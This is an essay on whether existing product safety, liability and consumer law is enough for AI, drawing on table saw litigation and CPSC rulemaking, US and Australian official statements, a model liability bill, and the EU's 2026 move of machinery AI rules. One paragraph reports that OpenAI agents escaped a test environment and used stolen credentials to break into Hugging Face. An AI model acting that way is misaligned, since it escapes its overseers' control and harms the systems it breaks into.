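# Does existing product safety law already cover AI? The claim and its test cases

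## What product safety law does, and what the claim about AI says

Three bodies of law deal with the dangers of what companies sell. Product safety law consists of public rules on what a company may sell, how products are checked before sale, and when the company must correct or recall them. Product liability is private law that lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker or seller. Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive conduct toward buyers, and public agencies do most of the enforcing. Much of this law is older than modern artificial intelligence, and much of it refers to products and trade practices in general. Regulators, companies and some legal scholars therefore say that it already applies to AI. Many of them also conclude that AI needs no law of its own, but that does not follow, as the example of an ordinary power tool shows.

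### A table saw, from design to recall

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. In 2005 a flooring contractor bought a small one, the Ryobi BTS15, for $179 at Home Depot. That April one of his workers, Carlos Osorio, was cutting a piece of wood lengthwise when his left hand slipped into the blade. Osorio sued. These facts come from the federal appeals court ruling in his case, *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (First Circuit, 2011).

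Product safety law applies to a saw like this from the design stage. It starts with the intended purpose, which is the use the maker declares for the product and against which others judge its safety. Declaring a narrow purpose does little to limit the maker's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also requires the manufacturer to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is use that the instructions do not intend but that predictable human behaviour may bring about, such as removing the blade guard to see the cut better. The manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, then guard against whatever remains, and only then warn about the rest. American rules are similar. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for consumer goods, includes among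 its examples of defects in *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018) a power tool with poor instructions and warnings, where foreseeable use or misuse could hurt someone. The tool counts as defective even if nobody has reported an injury.

The next step is conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, the maker of a hand-fed circular saw for wood may do this check itself if it builds the saw to harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and the authorities presume that a product which follows them meets the legal requirements. A maker that departs from the standards must use an outside body. The law in force until then, the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European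 Parliament and of the Council* (2006), also lists these saws for special procedures. The United States requires no such check before saws are sold, but there is a voluntary standard from Underwriters Laboratories, a private standards body. Where makers have adopted a voluntary standard, the CPSC can impose a mandatory one only if it finds that the voluntary one will probably not reduce the risk enough, or that too few makers will comply.

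Consumer protection law applies at the point of sale. It mostly governs what the seller tells the buyer, and regulators can enforce it before an accident happens. If Ryobi had advertised the BTS15 as stopping on contact with skin, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could have sued over the advertisement alone. They would have a much weaker case against an honest advertisement for a dangerous saw, although the ban on unfair practices can cover some harmful conduct that involves no false statement.

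Once people are using the saw, its maker must report possible hazards it learns about. According to the CPSC, companies must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, and they normally have ten working days to investigate if they are unsure whether it is reportable. The duty applies even if nobody has been injured, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), meeting a mandatory standard does not by itself remove it. The agency generally may not publish these reports unless the matter ends in a complaint, a settlement or something similar, so outsiders see only part of what the agency knows.

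The last public step is the recall, a formal correction or withdrawal of products already sold or in use. In 2009 One World Technologies, the company that Osorio sued, recalled about 3,000 table saws. The CPSC's *Ridgid Table Saws Sold Exclusively at Home Depot Recalled* (2009) explains that a shaft could fail when the owner fitted a stacked set of blades, which could then fly off the machine. The remedy was a repair. The CPSC's *DeWALT Recalls Nearly 1.4 Million Miter Saws* (2022) describes a much larger recall, over a rear guard that could break or come loose. The agency can order a firm to repair or replace a product or refund its buyers. But a firm that moves quickly can use the Fast Track programme, in which, according to the CPSC's recall handbook, staff make no preliminary finding that the product has a defect that presents a substantial hazard. Owners can therefore get a safe saw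 without anyone deciding whether the old one was legally defective.

### What counts as a defect

The 2009 recall concerned a part that could break. Osorio's saw cut what touched it, as its designers intended, so to win he needed a theory under which the saw was defective even though nothing in it had broken.

American product liability recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the classic example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. Failure to warn is a defect in the instructions or warnings, which typically omit a risk that users would not notice themselves. Courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, so the maker is liable even if it took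 all reasonable care. In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the maker was careless.

Design defects are harder to judge than other defects because a court has no blueprint to compare the product with. Courts have used two tests. The consumer-expectations test compares the product's danger with what an ordinary consumer would expect. It became more widely used after 1965, when the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of the law, adopted it. The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The third *Restatement*, of 1998, added a requirement that the claimant identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer version that would keep what is useful about the product. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half of the states have eliminated or restricted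 the consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility. Scholars disagree about how many states require an alternative design. Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted that strict version, while others count it as the majority rule. CALI's torts casebook *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* attributes part of the controversy to the fact that an alternative design seems to have changed from evidence a claimant may offer into something the claimant must prove.

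People expect a table saw's bare spinning blade to cut fingers, so a claim against the maker looks weak under the consumer expectations test. It can still succeed under the risk-utility test if the maker could have built a safer saw at a tolerable cost.

That was Osorio's case. Massachusetts courts weigh the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, the feasibility of a safer design, the cost of that design, and its drawbacks for the product and the consumer. Osorio's proposed alternative was SawStop, a mechanism that senses flesh on the blade, immediately stops it and drops it below the table. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, testified that he had shown it to Ryobi in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price of a saw, which is a lot for a $179 saw. Ryobi argued that it would make the saw heavier, less portable and more expensive, and Gass conceded under questioning that wet wood could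 set off the brake. Ryobi also pointed out that Osorio had used neither the guard nor the fence that guides the wood. Osorio answered that users commonly remove this equipment and that a designer should allow for it, which is again an argument about foreseeable misuse, here made to a jury.

The jury awarded $1.5 million. It found Osorio 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award, because the jury also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty, which in Massachusetts works much like strict liability. The First Circuit upheld the verdict. It held that it was up to the jury to balance the extra cost and weight, and that state law did not require Osorio to prove an alternative design that satisfied every factor.

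A dangerous product is not necessarily defective. The CPSC gives the example of a knife, which can cut people but has to be sharp to work. The agency's definition of defect applies only under its own statute, so a recall does not settle an injury suit, and a verdict does not automatically trigger a recall.

### Coverage and sufficiency

The coverage claim is that existing law applies to AI systems without exemption. The sufficiency claim is that existing law is enough without AI-specific law.

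Sharkey accepts the first claim but not the second. She thinks liability law can adapt to AI as it did to the car and to mass production, and that lawsuits also force the disclosure of information regulators lack about risks. But she treats liability on its own as a transitional strategy, and wants it combined with stringent review before release, as with drugs and medical devices. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends something close to the sufficiency claim. He argues that the general tools of tort, contract and criminal law already exist and are ready for new technology. He also argues that legislatures cannot know enough about a fast-moving field to write good rules for it, and that large firms tend to capture the rules that legislatures do write. He thinks new law should be rare, modest and general.

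Table saws show how the coverage claim can be true while the sufficiency claim is false. The reporting duty, the recall power and the injury suit all apply to them, and since January 2010 the voluntary standard has required a better guard. Yet in a proposal in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, the CPSC counted roughly 30,000 blade injuries a year in emergency departments from 2010 to 2021. It found no statistically significant trend, even after adjusting for the number of saws in use. The Osorio verdict came at the beginning of this period and had no visible effect on the injury numbers. Users were removing the new guards much as they had removed the old ones. Saws that sense contact had been on sale since 2004, but proposals to write that technology into the voluntary standard failed in 2015 and again in 2016.

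The CPSC proposed a rule that would require the saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger approaches the spinning blade at one metre per second. The agency expected the rule to prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. If those estimates are even roughly right, the general law was failing to prevent a great deal of avoidable harm.

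The industry disputed them. The Power Tool Institute, a trade group, warns in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that the price of saws would more than double, that manufacturers might leave the market, and that voluntary standards are already working. A CPSC study of 2017 injuries gives the last point some support, since it suggested a lower risk on saws with the newer guards, though the national totals did not fall. The proposal also had a problem that Dickinson would recognise. The people who first petitioned for the rule, in 2003, were associated with SawStop, whose patents kept a rival Bosch saw out of the country in 2017. Under new leadership, the CPSC dropped the proposal along with others in its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings*. The formal withdrawal appeared in the Federal Register (2025) that September.

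One can reasonably think the withdrawal was right, but the argument for it has to rest on prices, patents and injury counts. The fact that the law already covers table saws doesn't support the withdrawal, and the same argument is no stronger for AI.

### Five questions

Whether existing law is enough for a given AI system breaks down into five smaller questions.

1. Does the law reach the system? For a saw the answer is obvious. For software it can turn on whether a court or a statute treats the software as a product.

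2. Is there a standard to judge it by? A rubber finger and a limit in millimetres will do for a saw, because everyone knows what a saw is for. A general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many kinds of task and has no single intended purpose, offers no such obvious test.

3. Does anyone detect the failures? The injury totals for saws exist because the CPSC collects data from hospital emergency departments, where a cut finger is easy to recognise and to attribute.

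4. Can someone compel a correction? A power on paper may not be usable. The CPSC recently spent a period without a quorum, which limited its ability to issue subpoenas, according to a law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026). The quorum returned on 8 September 2026, as the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced.

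5. Do victims get compensation, and do makers get a reason to take care? These can come apart. Osorio got his verdict, but he also alleged that the big manufacturers had all stayed away from SawStop because they understood that once one of them adopted it, the others would face greater liability for not doing so. If he was right, the prospect of lawsuits was helping to keep a safety device off the market.

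The evidence on these questions varies in strength. Regulators and companies may assert more in public statements than a court will accept. Statutes establish what the law covers on paper. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which liability makes a producer careful, but only data can show whether an industry meets them. Comparing approval records with later accidents shows what the examiners missed, but the accidents they prevented are much harder to count. Recall files cover only the faults that somebody found. Agency cases often end in settlements in which the company admits nothing. An appellate ruling can bind other judges, while a jury's verdict decides only the case it heard. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that it may proceed. Private settlements and Fast Track recalls leave the legal question open.

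## Public statements: who says existing law is enough, and in what words

Officials who say existing law applies to AI usually don't claim that it is enough. That claim comes mostly from think tanks, trade bodies and some legal scholars, though one national government has come close to making it. These statements are good evidence of what each speaker wants or plans to do, but poor evidence of whether the law prevents injuries.

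### What officials have claimed

In April 2023 four US federal agencies issued a joint statement on automated systems: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Civil Rights Division of the Department of Justice, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its announcement that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The agencies were warning companies that existing laws covered these systems and that they could not blame the software, but they did not say that the laws they enforced were adequate. None of the four certifies products or orders recalls, so their statement has little to do with product safety law in the strict sense.

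State attorneys general have made the same claim. Several warned in a joint statement that consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and competition law already apply to anyone who develops or uses AI, according to CLEAR's *US attorneys general*, a July 2026 notice for professional regulators. Such laws can apply whether a company uses conventional software or a sophisticated model, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). But state legislators had introduced more than 250 AI bills by mid-2025, so they evidently thought new law could be needed even where existing law applied.

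Many attorneys general also think existing law is not enough. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, according to the Illinois Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They want federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents, and no pre-emption of state law. Their main example was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. The announcement notes that the same acts by a human would probably have been crimes. This is a problem for the claim that existing law is enough, because criminal law normally requires a person who intended the act. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve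 documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, which may lead to action under the laws they already have.

Australia has gone further towards saying that existing law is enough. In its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), the Australian Treasury asked how consumer law applies to AI goods and services and whether its protections are suitable. It concluded that consumer law, "when combined with other laws, can still protect consumers". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the finding as "broadly fit-for-purpose", despite the extra risks from systems that are autonomous, opaque or able to learn. The safety chapter of the government's December 2025 National AI Plan, *Keep Australians safe* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources), makes established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. In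 *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call this a "major reversal", because the government confirmed that it would not impose mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI.

Even the Australian government leaves room for new AI laws. It is setting up an AI Safety Institute to advise its regulators, expects those regulators to report gaps in the law, and says it will legislate if it has to. It has also been criminalising non-consensual deepfakes, a targeted new law that someone who thought existing law was entirely sufficient would call unnecessary. The Treasury reached its conclusion through a consultation about consumer law, so the finding is best read as officials' informed opinion of that law. It doesn't address the objection of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which calls reliance on older legislation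 a "structural gamble" because some AI risks fall under privacy, competition, employment and national security law at the same time.

### The case for leaving the law alone

The simplest argument that existing law is enough is that the law should address harm, whatever tool caused it. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2025) gives the example of a job candidate rejected because of his race. The candidate suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. The law already forbids the discrimination, so Lyons sees no need for a second law about algorithms.

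The principle that law governs conduct works well for discrimination and fraud, where the law defines a wrong by what someone did to the victim. But product safety law routinely sets rules for particular tools. European law has special procedures for hand-fed circular saws because they injure people in a characteristic way that a specific rule can address. Whether some AI systems are similar is a factual question that the principle can't settle.

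Lyons's second argument compares AI with human decision-makers. He mainly criticises the Colorado AI Act, which he says gives organisations a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination when they use AI to help with decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like. An organisation that complies gets only a presumption that it took reasonable care, which an opponent can rebut. An employer that relies on managers' hunches has no equivalent duty. If the software is less biased than the managers, the law pushes employers towards the more biased option. Lyons adds that software can be tested and corrected in ways that people can't. He also expects large companies to absorb the compliance costs more easily than start-ups and charities.

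This objection is serious if the software is the safer choice. But Lyons only says that well-calibrated systems *can* reduce discrimination, and software being easy to test is also a reason to require testing. His position is also narrower than the claim that existing law is enough. He praises a Utah law that makes companies disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI, which is a light duty but one specific to AI. He also accepts that AI may expose gaps in the law, and would fill them with general rules that apply to human decisions too.

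Dickinson argues from history that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later required papal authorisation for new publications. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, the Senate held hearings, and the publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid regulation. Dickinson argues that courts applying general principles adapt to new technology without these panics.

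He also explains that early rules may lock in the designs of the day. Updating them is slow because rulemaking requires so much procedure that agencies avoid it altogether, a problem lawyers call ossification. A Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages is a recent example of the burden on small firms. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

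The table saw proceeding, which began with a petition in 2003 and ended with a withdrawal in 2025, fits Dickinson's account of slow rulemaking. His history of printed matter is a weaker guide to physical products such as table saws, which send tens of thousands of people to emergency departments each year. Seat belts are a closer comparison, and an early, technology-specific rule looks good in that case. The three-point belt dates from 1959, some states required seat belts in new cars by 1961, and the whole country did by 1968. Those dates come from a court brief by the US Chamber of Commerce, which cites them to show how quickly a novelty can become standard equipment.

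### An argument that depends on adjustments

The most detailed legal argument concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across buyers through the price. Economists call a party in this position the least-cost avoider, and liability law often tries to make that party bear the loss. Herbosch argues that users should be liable when they understood the risk and took it anyway, as when a doctor treats a patient solely on a chatbot's reading of the symptoms.

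Herbosch then concedes that victims may be unable to show that careless development caused their injury, since even a carefully built system makes some mistakes. He suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice called loss of chance, under which the court multiplies the total harm by the probability that the defendant's conduct caused it. If a patient suffered $1 million of harm and there was a 30 percent chance that the developer's carelessness caused it, the award would be $300,000. The patient would get nothing under the ordinary rule, which requires a claimant to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm.

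The categories of defect pose a second difficulty. Most wrong outputs come from training, so courts would usually treat them as design defects and weigh risk against utility, rather than apply the strict liability used for manufacturing defects. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, so that strict liability would apply. He says the incentives for safety are insufficient without such a change.

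He calls these "targeted adjustments", but they would decide who wins many cases, so his article is better evidence that the law *could* become sufficient than that it already is. A defender of sufficiency can correctly reply that judges can make the adjustments without an AI statute, which is how much of product liability law developed. But judges can only rule on the cases that injured people bring, and different states may adopt different rules.

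### Replies, and a bill that splits the question

The most basic reply is that courts have not settled whether AI is a product. If it isn't, the doctrines Herbosch relies on don't apply. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) starts from this problem. It is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI. The group says developers argue in practice that state product liability law doesn't apply to them. It thinks product liability is the right tool, but that a statute is needed to make it apply.

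The bill would cover general-purpose models that were trained with 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. Under each state's existing law, such a model would count as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. Contracts that shift the developer's liability onto other businesses would be void. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would look at human control mechanisms, security and safety protocols, and testing before release.

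The Institute promises all this "without creating additional regulation". That is fair in that the bill sets up no agency and no licence, but it is still an AI-specific law, and Dickinson's objection to fixing a technical measure too early could be raised against its threshold. A chatbot built on a model trained with less computing power would fall outside the bill, though it could harm a user in the same way. Its maker might even argue that, by naming the largest models, the legislature had left smaller ones out of product liability. A broader proposal in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

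Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks people exaggerate the problem of tracing harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court can infer fault without examining the software. That inference works because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light. It helps less when a chatbot gives bad advice in a long conversation and there is no agreed standard for what it should have written. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while the norms of reasonable care are still forming.

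Deliberate misuse makes harm even harder to trace. The Institute for Law & AI, where Herbosch is a senior research scholar, warns that courts may decide a criminal's misuse of a model breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the victim. The victim could then sue only the criminal, who may have no money.

Both sides can use the objection that agencies lack staff and expertise. Dickinson cites the scholar Gary Marchant, who writes that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. This undermines the idea that existing agencies can cope. But Dickinson argues that agencies short of expertise will rely on the industry for it, and a new statute enforced by the same overstretched staff would have the same weakness. The objection supports hiring people who understand the systems, which Australia is trying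 to do with its institute.

### The Chamber of Commerce before legislators and judges

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, has recently addressed both lawmakers and a court on these questions. Its *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) tells policymakers to "rely on existing laws and voluntary standards" for AI-related harms such as fraud. This comes close to saying that existing law is enough, but the Chamber makes an exception for gaps, which it wants Congress to fill according to risk. It also wants Congress to stop states from passing sweeping AI laws.

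In a letter to the White House science office, Richards (2025), a policy director at the Chamber, asked agencies to examine how current laws already regulate AI, but he also asked for relief from several of those laws. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is hard to do with some complex models, so he proposed an "explainability safe harbor". He also wanted looser guidance on banks' models and argued that discrimination claims involving AI should require proof of intent.

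In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other groups asked a federal appeals court to overturn a $243 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs had argued that the 2019 car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that these features were not industry custom in 2019 and that ordinary buyers did not expect them. It adds that such braking could react to nonexistent hazards and cause rear-end collisions. The Chamber calls the verdict a "dramatic expansion" of Florida law and says it would act as an "innovation tax", because Tesla might have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance.

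The two positions are compatible, since one can want courts to apply existing law and also think that a jury misapplied it. The Chamber accepts both of Florida's tests for a defect, argues from Florida precedents, and doesn't ask for an exemption for software. It also sought narrow liability in the European Union. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute of Legal Reform's *Comments on the Proposed Product Liability Directive*, it said that the old definition of a product was "largely fit for purpose" and that manufacturers should not be liable for consumers' misuse.

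In court, the Chamber defends a narrower version of existing law than its advice to legislators seems to imply. Its brief quotes Florida's consumer-expectations test in full, including the words "when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner", but three pages later restates the maker's duty and mentions only intended use. Yet drivers who stop paying attention when a system is steering for them are an obvious candidate for foreseeable misuse. The Chamber also relies heavily on industry custom, while the Florida statute it cites refers to the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The two can differ greatly. SawStop was known years before Osorio's accident, and the big saw makers had still not adopted it. If custom set the standard, manufacturers could avoid liability for omitting a safety device by all declining to use it.

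The brief also makes the broader claim that reasonable design choices are a matter for "engineers and safety regulators" and that injury suits should not penalise those choices. Taken literally, this would remove most design-defect suits from the existing law that is supposed to make AI statutes unnecessary, and leave the work to regulators. In attacking the verdict's $200 million in punitive damages, the Chamber points out that federal civil penalties for violating the vehicle safety statute stop at $21,000 per vehicle and $105 million for a related series of violations. It offers these figures as proof that the jury went too far, but they also show how much smaller the financial threat would be, apart from the cost of any recall, if regulators alone policed the design.

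## European certification law and the 2026 decision on machinery

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was going to impose duties on AI in machinery on top of those in existing machinery law. In July 2026, before the new duties took effect, EU legislators removed most of them. Machinery law will now govern AI in machines, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, must add AI requirements to it by August 2028. The AI Act and medical device law both still apply to AI in medical devices.

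### How a product gets its CE mark

European product law begins with essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve and let the maker decide how to achieve it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, for example, a protective device must keep people from reaching parts that are moving. The maker assesses the machine's risks, works out which requirements apply, and collects the evidence in a technical file.

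Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. Makers don't have to follow them, but those that choose another solution have to show in their file that it meets the requirements. The standards can also be wrong. France has formally objected to one for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on rollover accidents, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

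Makers of most machinery then check conformity themselves, but the Machinery Regulation lists two groups of exceptions. Some products always need an outside check by a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national authority. Others, like the table saw, need one only when the maker can't rely on harmonised standards alone. The notified body may examine a specimen and leave the maker to ensure that later units match it, or it may assess the maker's whole quality system or each unit.

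Finally, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, and no government office has to approve it. The revised Product Liability Directive and national law, not the mark, determine who pays for an injury.

National market surveillance authorities oversee machines after sale. For at least ten years, they can demand the technical file, including the source code if they need it to check compliance. A maker with reason to believe that a machine doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if the machine endangers people.

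Enforcement is weaker than these powers suggest. At the April 2026 meeting, the European Commission said that the surveillance authorities were under-resourced and that the current rules were failing to keep non-compliant products off the market. It had also commissioned a study of machinery accidents. The study could not use the European Injury Database because the data were incompatible, so it relies mostly on accidents at work.

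### Section A and Section B of the AI Act

The AI Act applies the same method to AI systems it classes as high-risk. It sets requirements, leaves the detail to harmonised standards, and requires a conformity assessment before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the main subjects: data governance, risk management, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, logging, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

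The Act classes AI in a regulated product as high-risk if the sector's own law requires an outside conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. It also classes some stand-alone uses as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification.

Annex I of the AI Act sorts the sector laws into two groups. For products under a Section A law, the AI Act's duties apply along with the sector's law. The maker follows the sector's assessment procedure, which then also covers the AI requirements. For products under a Section B law, such as civil aviation, the sector's law governs and very little of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for those sectors.

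*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

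The machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it. They reached one on 7 May. Parliament adopted it on 16 June in the resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

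### A robot arm that stops near people

Suppose a factory installs a robot arm with a camera and a neural network that recognises people. When someone comes too close, the arm stops. The maker trained the network before sale, and it has not learned anything since.

The network is clearly a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed that term to exclude AI that only helps users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that only finds the arm a faster route might be excluded, but the term still covers a system whose purpose is to keep the arm from hitting people.

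It is much less clear whether an outside body has to check the network. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires this check for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The rule applies whether the maker sells the system separately or builds it into a machine, though for a built-in system the outside body has to assess only that system. The recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, justify the rule by these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. They exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions.

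The arm's network fits neither description well. It learned its behaviour from data, but the behaviour no longer changes. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems also have fixed parameters. Intertek reads the Regulation as concerned with what a system can do, not only with when it learns. That reading could bring fixed networks under the compulsory check, which would mean more work for companies like Intertek.

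If the narrower reading is right, the most common kind of AI is exempt from the compulsory outside check. A maker selling the vision system separately, as a device that detects people, could assess it without an outside body if harmonised standards covered all the requirements. If the arm's maker built the system into its own machine, neither group of exceptions would obviously apply, and the maker could do the whole assessment itself. The AI requirements due in 2028 might not apply to the system either, because they cover only high-risk AI, and whether the system counts as high-risk depends on the sector's rules for outside assessment.

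An official guide could clear this up, although it will not bind courts. The Commission has released four chapters of it, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status report last updated on 11 November 2026.

The table lists the checks each law would require on the arm, assuming the system counts as self-evolving and high-risk. The right-hand column contains AI Act requirements that the Commission must now reflect in machinery law.

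| Subject | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | People cannot reach moving parts; a failed component stops the arm | Accuracy and robustness of the network |
| Training images | No specific requirement | Quality of the training, validation and test data, including bias |
| Limits on behaviour | No action outside the defined task and movement space; no dangerous change to settings through learning | Risk management; human oversight |
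| Records | Safety software versions for five years; data on safety decisions for one year | Automatic logs |
| Tampering | Protection of safety-critical software and data; evidence of any intervention | Cybersecurity |
| People nearby | Understandable signals about what the arm will do; limits on psychological stress | Transparency about how the system works |
| After sale | Correction, withdrawal or recall; notice to authorities of a danger | Monitoring of performance; reports of serious incidents |

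The two columns overlap a good deal, which supports the industry's complaint about duplication. The biggest difference concerns the training images. If they included few people kneeling, the arm might fail to recognise a worker who has knelt to pick up a dropped part. Existing law covers this failure, because the arm breaches the Machinery Regulation if the worker can reach it while it moves. But an examiner who tests the arm only with people standing might never discover the problem. The AI Act's data requirements would direct the maker to the gap in the images before the arm went on sale.

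### Duplicate costs and postponed safeguards

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital industries, led a letter from more than 50 associations asking for such a change. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the association welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would avoid up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year.

That figure is a maximum, and DIGITALEUROPE gives little support for it. It attributes the figure to a March 2025 report on AI Act standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, but does not explain which of the costs are duplicates. The saving will also shrink once machinery law has its own AI requirements, because the maker of the robot arm will have to pay to meet those. "Double conformity assessment" overstates the problem, since Section A already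 makes the AI requirements part of the sector's procedure. Some of the saving is still real, because manufacturers would have faced two sets of standards and duties, and notified bodies would have needed a further designation for AI.

MedTech Europe, which represents medical technology companies, wanted the same treatment for its members. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argues for a single pathway in which the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests would include the AI requirements. It says that device law is already rigorous and that adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar". But if the AI Act adds nothing, there is little reason to add its requirements to device law. The argument for a single pathway is stronger if it is based on the burden of complying with two.

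Health Action International, an advocacy group, opposed the plan for medical devices in March 2026, while Parliament was considering it. Its paper *Medical AI at Risk* objects that copying the safeguards into device law makes them depend on later delegated acts and standards, whose timing and content are not guaranteed. It adds that device law does not fully address biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients, and that device law places few duties on hospitals, although many risks arise from how doctors use a system.

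The group was writing about medicine, but most of its objections can be tested against the machinery deal. The final text largely meets the objection about timing, at least on paper, because the new machinery requirements are due on the day the AI Act's duties would have begun. If the Commission misses that date, the AI Act's duties will not apply instead, and machines will have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

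The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the core requirements for high-risk systems, plus those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that legislators meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on the delegated acts.

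The list leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system. The factory running the robot arm would have been a deployer, so the group's complaint about hospitals also applies to factories. The gap may matter less in factories, because employers have duties under workplace safety law and the Machinery Regulation lets member states set rules to protect workers using machines.

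### Missing standards and the new dates

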